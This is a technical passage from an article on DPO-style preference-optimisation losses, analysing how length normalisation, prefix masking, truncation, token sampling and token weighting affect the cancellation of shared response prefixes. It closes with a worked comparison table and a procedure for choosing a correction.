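Length normalisation gives the two copies of a shared token different weights whenever the responses differ in length. A loss that treats the prefix and the suffixes differently can avoid this. Suppose the two copies of each shared token have equal weights. Adding a constant to every token's log-ratio then changes the margin by that constant times

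$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} w_t - \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} v_t,$$

the difference between the total weights of the two suffixes. A loss can therefore cancel the shared prefix and also ignore a uniform gain per token, provided that the two suffixes have the same total weight. Plain DPO meets only the first condition, because its suffix totals for the pencil pair are 20 and 40.

The prefix coefficients and pencil-pair weights below are derived by applying the equal-weight test to the published formulas, and the papers do not report them. The values leave out $\beta$ and the pair's weight.

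### Dividing by suffix length

The most direct correction removes the shared tokens from the score and divides what remains by its own length:

$$\Delta_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} a_t^w - \frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} a_t^l.$$

The shared tokens can be moved into the prompt during data preparation, or kept in the response with their terms masked. Both methods give the same loss if the tokens stay the same. The prefix coefficient is zero and each suffix has a total weight of 1, so the loss meets both conditions. The same change works for SimPO.

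The mask and the new divisor have to be used together. If the code divides by suffix length but leaves the prefix in the sums, each shared token in the pencil pair gets a coefficient of 1/20 − 1/40 = 0.025, which is 15 times the coefficient from ordinary length normalisation.

Each chosen suffix token in the pencil pair has a weight of 0.05, and each rejected one has a weight of 0.025. With suffix log-ratios of 3 and −5, the margin is 0.275, compared with 0.078 when dividing by the full lengths. A $\beta$ of 3 roughly matches the strength of summed DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, because the suffixes average 30 tokens. A $\beta$ of 11, which suits full-length averages, would be far too strong.

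No single $\beta$ suits every pair, however. If two JSON records differ only in their last three tokens, each of those tokens has a weight of 1/3. With $\beta = 3$, each token's slope at the start of training is 0.5, ten times the slope under summed DPO. If such a pair is mislabeled, the resulting error is concentrated on a few tokens. A minimum divisor, such as 20 tokens, limits this without affecting the prefix coefficient, although suffix totals then differ when only one suffix is shorter than the minimum. It also prevents division by zero when one response is the beginning of the other and has no end marker.

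Suffix division has a side effect at the divergence point, where unequal weights stop the softmax normaliser from cancelling. If token 69 has probability 0.6 and token 79 has probability 0.3, the derivative of the margin is 0.035 for the logit of 69, −0.0325 for that of 79 and −0.0025 for all other tokens together. The combined derivative for the other tokens is 7% of that for 69 in magnitude, compared with about 2% under full-length normalisation.

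### Starting from correct earlier steps

Step-DPO's dataset puts the shared prefix in the prompt. Each prompt includes the correct steps so far, and the two responses, one correct and one incorrect, begin at the step where one solution goes wrong.

With summed scores, moving the earlier steps makes no difference to the update. Where the responses end matters more. If each contains only the next step, the pencil pair becomes 69 tokens against 79, and the 39 tokens after the mistake drop out of the loss. The two responses then have nearly the same length, so little length bias remains to correct. This approach requires locating the error, and the loss no longer trains the later steps directly.

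A recent reinforcement-learning method uses an explicit prefix mask. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, let a model attempt a problem until it produces a wrong solution. The model then picks out the first wrong step in that solution, goes back to the point before it, and samples several new continuations. Each continuation $i$ receives a reward for its final answer. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives the continuation's advantage $\hat{A}_i$. For a group of $G$ continuations, the loss is

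$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x^*, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $x^*$ is the prompt together with the retained steps, and $T_i$ counts only the tokens after them.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if the loss did not divide by $T_i$, the shared steps would cancel even without a mask, as they do in DPO. Dividing by full length would break the cancellation. For example, if two correct continuations of 20 tokens and two incorrect ones of 40 all follow the same 80 tokens, with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, each shared token would keep a coefficient of $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2}{100} - \frac{2}{120}\right) = \frac{1}{1200}$.

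This method had the best result on seven of ten benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A control version that restarted from a random step used the same mask and division but performed only about as well as GRPO, a standard method that samples every solution from the original prompt. The benefit therefore seems to depend on finding a good place to restart, not on the mask alone.

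The coding results were also worse when the shared text contained a mistake. Samanta and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, independently locate the first error. About half of the restarts were at or before that error. The trained model solved 28.7% of the problems within four attempts when the retained steps had no errors, and 16.3% when they contained the first error. A mask stops training from directly reinforcing a wrong step, but the model still has to recover from that step in every continuation.

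### Dividing both responses by one length

If both sums have the same divisor $c$, each shared token has weight $1/c$ in both responses and cancels. If $c$ is the average length, it equals 110 for the pencil pair, and each suffix token has weight 0.0091. The weights total 0.18 for the chosen suffix and 0.36 for the rejected suffix.

The margin is $\Delta/c$, so this loss is DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each pair. It stops long pairs from producing large margins just because they contain many tokens. It doesn't correct for the difference in length within a pair, so the rejected pencil suffix still has twice the weight of the chosen one. If every token's log-ratio rises by 0.05, the margin falls by 1/110. Using the same $c$ for the whole dataset would only change the value of $\beta$.

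*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that averages each response's log-ratios over its own length, then multiplies the margin by the average of the two lengths. This returns the margin to roughly its scale in DPO, so the same $\beta$ still works. But each token has a weight of 1.1 in the chosen pencil solution and 0.917 in the rejected one, so the shared prefix keeps a coefficient of 0.183 instead of canceling.

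### A length penalty

A length correction can also leave the token weights alone. Park and colleagues' *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term for the difference in length inside the sigmoid. In its usual form, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \kappa(m - n)\big),$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$. The lengths of the recorded responses don't depend on the model's parameters, so the extra term has no gradient. Shared tokens still cancel, and each suffix token keeps a weight of 1. Only the weight of the whole pair changes.

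*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss as a baseline, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.05$. With those values, the pencil pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ instead of 0.50, because its chosen response is 20 tokens shorter. With the labels swapped, it starts at 0.27. A gap of 100 tokens gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer has almost no effect on training at first. Because the penalty changes how much each pair counts, a $\kappa$ that suits small gaps can effectively discard much of a dataset with large ones.

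The length penalty has had mixed results. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) evaluated checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released for both losses. On AlpacaEval 2, the penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 21.2% for a Mistral base model and from 43.8% to 46.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It lowered the rate from 36.1% to 32.2% for the instruction-tuned Mistral model and from 25.4% to 21.9% for the Llama base model.

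### Reducing the weight of the longer response's tail

Liu and colleagues propose another correction, LD-DPO. It gives weight 1 to every token up to the length of the shorter response and a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 ($\alpha$ in the paper) to each token after that. The shared prefix can't be longer than the shorter response, so its tokens have weight 1 in both responses and cancel.

For the pencil pair, the chosen suffix keeps its total of 20. The rejected suffix has 20 tokens at full weight and 20 at weight $\omega$, for a total of $20 + 20\omega$. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives plain DPO, $\omega = 0.5$ gives totals of 20 and 30, and $\omega = 0$ gives equal totals. Lowering $\omega$ also makes the model learn less from anything that appears only in the tail.

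Liu and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on UltraFeedback. They report better results than DPO on general chat benchmarks, with responses 10% to 40% shorter. They also found that stronger models were less sensitive to length during DPO training, so the best $\omega$ will vary by model.

The LD-DPO paper's explanation of the length problem is less convincing than its method. The explanation relies on the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses, each of which is inversely proportional in size to the response's probability. In the pencil example, the untrained model gives the responses total log-probabilities of −26 and −40, so the derivative for the rejected response is about 1.2 million times as large. But training adjusts parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the response's own probability.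 This cancels the inverse proportionality, so the gradients of the two log-probabilities have equal weight. Length affects the DPO gradient through the number of token terms, and LD-DPO does reduce the influence of that number.

### Weights that fall with position

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces D²PO, which multiplies each token's log-ratio by $d^{\,t}$, where $d$ is slightly below 1 and $t$ is the token's position, counted from zero. D²PO uses the same weights for both responses, and a shared token is at the same position in each, so its coefficient is $d^{\,t} - d^{\,t} = 0$. The reference-free version sums weighted log-probabilities without dividing by length, so the shared tokens cancel there too.

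If $d = 0.98$, for example, the weights from any token onwards add up to at most 50 times that token's weight. Two responses of 500 and 1,000 tokens that differ from the start would therefore have almost equal total weights. The suffixes in the pencil pair are too short for the decay to even out their totals, which are 3.3 and 5.5.

A long shared prefix causes a different problem, because the first token after it has weight $d^{\,k}$, which is 0.20 for the pencil pair and about 0.00004 after 500 shared tokens. Since the prefix cancels, the margin is $d^{\,k}$ times what it would be if the decay started at the divergence point. D²PO thus lowers the effective $\beta$ for pairs that diverge late, from 0.1 to 0.02 in the pencil example. Its largest weights fall on the shared tokens, which get no direct gradient. Using $d^{\,t-k}$ in the suffixes would remove this effect and raise the pencil totals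 to 16.6 and 27.7.

Shao and colleagues chose the schedule after observing that DPO changes a model's predictions most at early positions. They report gains over DPO of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. Both are chat benchmarks, so the gains are weak evidence of how well the schedule works on training pairs in which the decisive token comes after a long shared opening.

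### Cutting both responses to the same length

POET cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one before training. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to DPO and SimPO without changing either loss. After the cut, both responses in the pencil pair have 100 tokens and both suffixes have 20.

With DPO, truncation has the same effect on the preference terms as LD-DPO with $\omega = 0$. With SimPO, it also restores the cancellation, because the two divisors are now equal, so the prefix coefficient is 1/100 − 1/100 = 0. Both suffix totals are 20 under DPO and 0.2 under SimPO. The two weights at the divergence point are equal again, so the loss directly changes only two logits. The same holds for length-normalised DPO and averaged IPO.

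POET stands for "Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training", but its "prefix" means the early part of a response, whether or not the other response shares it. Xiao and colleagues argue that early tokens deserve more attention because the model is less certain of them and because early mistakes affect everything that follows. But POET does not directly train the model on early tokens that both responses share.

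Their theoretical case assumes that, after enough tokens, the two truncated responses have about the same expected future reward. If so, training on truncated pairs leads to the same optimal model as training on full ones. To test the assumption, they cut the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two models complete them, and scored the completions with a reward model. The gap in quality appeared early, grew with the length of the retained text, and then levelled off.

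The plateau supports the assumption only if each token receives credit as soon as it improves the expected outcome. If the reward comes only when a response is finished, the expected score of the completions is the expected future reward, and a steady gap in that score would contradict the assumption.

Truncation works only if the decisive difference between the responses comes before the cut. In the pencil pair it does, since the error is at position 81. But if the rejected response works slowly towards the right answer and then changes it in its last sentence, truncation removes the mistake and training penalises correct work. When the chosen response is the longer one, truncation can remove its final answer.

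It also removes the end marker from the longer response. If that response is the chosen one, the only end marker left in the pair is the rejected one, so the pair directly discourages stopping at that point. In a dataset where most chosen responses are longer, this could encourage long outputs. One remedy would be to keep the end marker's term for both responses, though the number of scored tokens would then differ slightly.

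The published version of the paper by Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reports improvements of up to 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with up to 15.6 in the preprint, and overall gains on other tasks. These maximums don't show the typical gain, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of cancellation from the effect of dropping the tails.

### Sampling the same number of tokens

Lu and colleagues' main method, SamPO, also scores the same number of tokens in both responses, but picks them at random. It draws $s = \min(m, n)$ tokens, the length of the shorter response, uniformly from each response and sums their log-ratios. The shorter response keeps all its tokens, and each token of the longer response is kept with probability $s$ divided by that response's length.

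The expected prefix coefficient is therefore

$$\frac{s}{m} - \frac{s}{n} = s\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is the coefficient from length normalisation multiplied by the shorter length. For the pencil pair, it is $1 - 100/120 = 1/6$. In any one training step, a shared token either cancels completely (with probability 5/6) or keeps a coefficient of 1 (with probability 1/6). On average, about 13 of the 80 shared tokens fail to cancel. If the labels were swapped, those tokens would get a coefficient of −1.

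The expected suffix totals are 20 and 33.3, so the prefix has 20% of the expected absolute weight, as it does under length normalisation. In expectation, SamPO's margin is the length-normalised margin times $s$. SamPO's expected gradient differs slightly, because the pair's weight also changes with the tokens drawn. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because averaging smooths out the variation among tokens. They report that SamPO improves on DPO by 5% to 12%.

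Shao and colleagues describe SamPO as limiting the calculation to the range of the shorter response. Implementing that description would cut off the longer response's tail and keep the shared prefix balanced, as POET does. The published formula instead samples tokens from the whole response, which does not keep the prefix balanced.

Sampling only from the suffixes would restore the balance. The pencil pair would then contribute all 20 chosen suffix tokens and a random 20 of the 40 rejected ones, and the prefix coefficient would be zero in every draw.

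To show how length biases DPO's rewards, Lu and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback into two sets of 27,000 pairs, one with longer chosen responses and one with shorter ones. Splitting a dataset with long shared prefixes in a similar way could show whether the sign of the prefix coefficient matters in practice.

### Token weights computed from the whole response

Giving both responses the same total weight doesn't guarantee that their shared prefix cancels if each token's weight depends on the rest of the response. In the attention-weighted loss of Huang and colleagues, the model compares each pair in both orders and its attention is averaged, which makes the attention to two copies of a shared token more alike. But the loss then divides by the response's average attention, which depends on the suffix, so the two copies can still get different weights.

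Suppose both copies receive the same raw attention $A$. Apart from the special treatment of the first token, the prefix coefficient is

$$A\left(\frac{1}{\bar{A}^w} - \frac{1}{\bar{A}^l}\right),$$

where $\bar{A}^w$ and $\bar{A}^l$ are the average attention per token in the two responses. With $A = 0.0020$ and averages of 0.0025 and 0.0020, the two weights are 0.8 and 1.0, and the coefficient is −0.2. The coefficient is negative here because the chosen suffix attracts more attention, which is a poor reason to lower the probability of the text before it.

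The weights also vary widely. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their standard deviation within a chosen response averaged 0.0126, while the average weight in a response of typical length is about 0.0028. A modest relative difference between the two weights of a heavily weighted shared token can therefore have more effect than many ordinary tokens. Giving both copies of each shared token the average of their two final weights would cancel the shared prefix, but the total weights of the two suffixes would then generally differ.

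ConfPO selects tokens by the model's own confidence, keeping a token only if its probability is at or below the mean token probability of its response. A shared token has the same probability $p$ in both responses, but the two means usually differ because of the suffixes. If the mean is 0.80 in the chosen response and 0.76 in the rejected one, ConfPO keeps a shared token with $p = 0.50$ in both responses, one with $p = 0.90$ in neither, and one with $p = 0.78$ only in the chosen response.

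In the version of ConfPO based on DPO, these three tokens have prefix coefficients of 0, 0 and +1. Within a pair, the coefficients of all uncancelled shared tokens have the same sign, which depends on which response has the higher mean. The SimPO version also divides by the number of tokens selected. If it selects 40 tokens from the chosen response and 50 from the rejected one, a shared token that passes both tests has a coefficient of 1/40 − 1/50 = 0.005, and one that passes only in the chosen response has a coefficient of 1/40 = 0.025. Using one threshold for both responses would restore exact cancellation in the DPO version, but the divisors in the SimPO version would still be unequal.

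Yoon and colleagues report that, on a Mistral base model, token selection raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 27.1% to 28.9% for SimPO and from 18.1% to 23.3% for DPO. Selecting the same proportion of tokens at random lowered SimPO's win rate to 23.3%. Independent random selection at a rate of 40% would pick a shared token in one response but not the other 48% of the time, so it adds noise to the prefix as well as discarding information. That noise is probably a small part of the decline, because UltraFeedback responses tend to share little opening text.

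Weights that depend only on the token type avoid the problem. Saini and colleagues count token types in both responses of the first 4,000 training pairs, mask each type that makes up more than 0.2% of the tokens, and keep the mask fixed throughout training. A comma in the shared prefix has weight 0 in both copies and "pencils" has weight 1 in both, so each cancels. The method doesn't divide by the number of tokens it retains. If it did, a retained shared token wouldn't cancel when the two responses had different numbers of retained tokens.

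Fixed masking doesn't correct for length. If it removed half of each pencil suffix, the totals would still differ, at 10 and 20. An end marker occurs once per complete response, so it exceeds the 0.2% threshold when complete responses average fewer than 500 tokens. Exempting it from the mask preserves the direct signal for when to stop.

A test with a separate reward model supports the choice of tokens. The model's rankings matched human preferences 67.8% of the time on full responses, 61.4% after Saini and colleagues deleted the frequent tokens, and 56.7% after they deleted an equal number of tokens at random. When the model saw only the frequent tokens, its rankings matched 51.7% of the time, close to chance.

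### The averaging operator

The conflict between length normalisation and cancellation might seem to come from adding the division by hand. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, derive the division from the RLHF objective instead. They define an operator $F$ that replaces a model's response probabilities with

$$\pi_F(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z(x)},$$

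where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. They apply $F$ to the reference model, find the best model for the RLHF objective relative to the result, and then reverse $F$. The reward becomes

$$R(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z'(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses. The logistic loss then gives length-normalised DPO, and a squared loss gives averaged IPO. The prefix coefficient is still $\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{n}$, so the derivation justifies averaging but does not make the shared tokens cancel.

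The paper's formula for reversing $F$, which raises each probability to the power $|y|$ and rescales, is not quite right. Applied to $\pi_F$, it gives $\pi(y \mid x)/Z(x)^{|y|}$ before rescaling, and rescaling does not remove the length-dependent factor. $Z(x)$ is also infinite unless responses have a maximum length, because the number of possible responses grows much faster than their averaged probabilities shrink. With a maximum length, the loss is still valid, because its derivation only requires applying $F$ to both models.

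The derivation works for any prompt, including one that already contains the shared prefix. In that case $|y|$ counts only the suffix, and the result is the suffix-length loss described at the start. Dividing by suffix length therefore has the same theoretical basis as ordinary length normalisation, applied to a longer prompt. When Grinsztajn and colleagues experimented with averaging over full responses, they found a trade-off between output length and score.

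### Choosing a correction

The table gives the weights for the pencil pair, with 80 shared tokens and responses of 100 and 120.

| Method | One shared token | Chosen suffix, total | Rejected suffix, total | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by own length | +0.0017 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Pushes on the prefix |
| Mask prefix, divide by suffix length | 0 | 1 | 1 | Large weights in short suffixes |
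| Divide both by 110 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Length imbalance remains |
| Length penalty | 0 | 20 | 40 | Can silence pairs with large gaps |
| LD-DPO, $\omega = 0.5$ | 0 | 20 | 30 | Weaker signal from the tail |
| D²PO, $d = 0.98$ | 0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | Late differences count for little |
| POET with DPO | 0 | 20 | 20 | Discards the tail |
| POET with SimPO | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Discards the tail |
| SamPO, expected values | +0.17 | 20 | 33.3 | Pushes on the prefix, with added noise |

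No published experiment compares these methods on pairs with long shared prefixes, so the following procedure rests on the derivations.

1. **Measure the prefix.** After tokenisation and truncation, record $k$, $m$ and $n$ for every pair and calculate the prefix's share of the weight under ordinary length normalisation. If the share is below about 2% for nearly all pairs, keep the existing loss. The 2% is a rule of thumb, and a dataset that repeats the same opening thousands of times may need a stricter limit.
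2. **Check the length gap.** If the prefixes are long but the responses have almost the same length, plain DPO is enough. Records that differ in one label usually fall into this group.
3. **See which response is longer.** Dividing by full length is riskier where the chosen response is longer, so these pairs have the strongest case for a different loss. Where it is shorter, the division does harm mainly when the shared text is wrong.
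4. **Match the correction to the suffixes.** If both suffixes usually have a few dozen tokens or more, mask the prefix, divide by suffix length and retune $\beta$. If some are very short, use LD-DPO or POET, provided that the important difference comes before the shorter response ends. If it may come later, plain DPO with a mild length penalty keeps all the evidence.
5. **Decide separately whether to train the shared text.** Add a supervised term on it only if the text is known to be correct and the model is unsure of it. If it is known to be wrong, replace the pair with one whose responses diverge before the error.
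6. **Test the implementation.** Run the numerical check on pairs with a longer chosen response and on pairs with a shorter one, using log-probabilities that differ from the reference model's. For a method that samples tokens, average the result over many draws.
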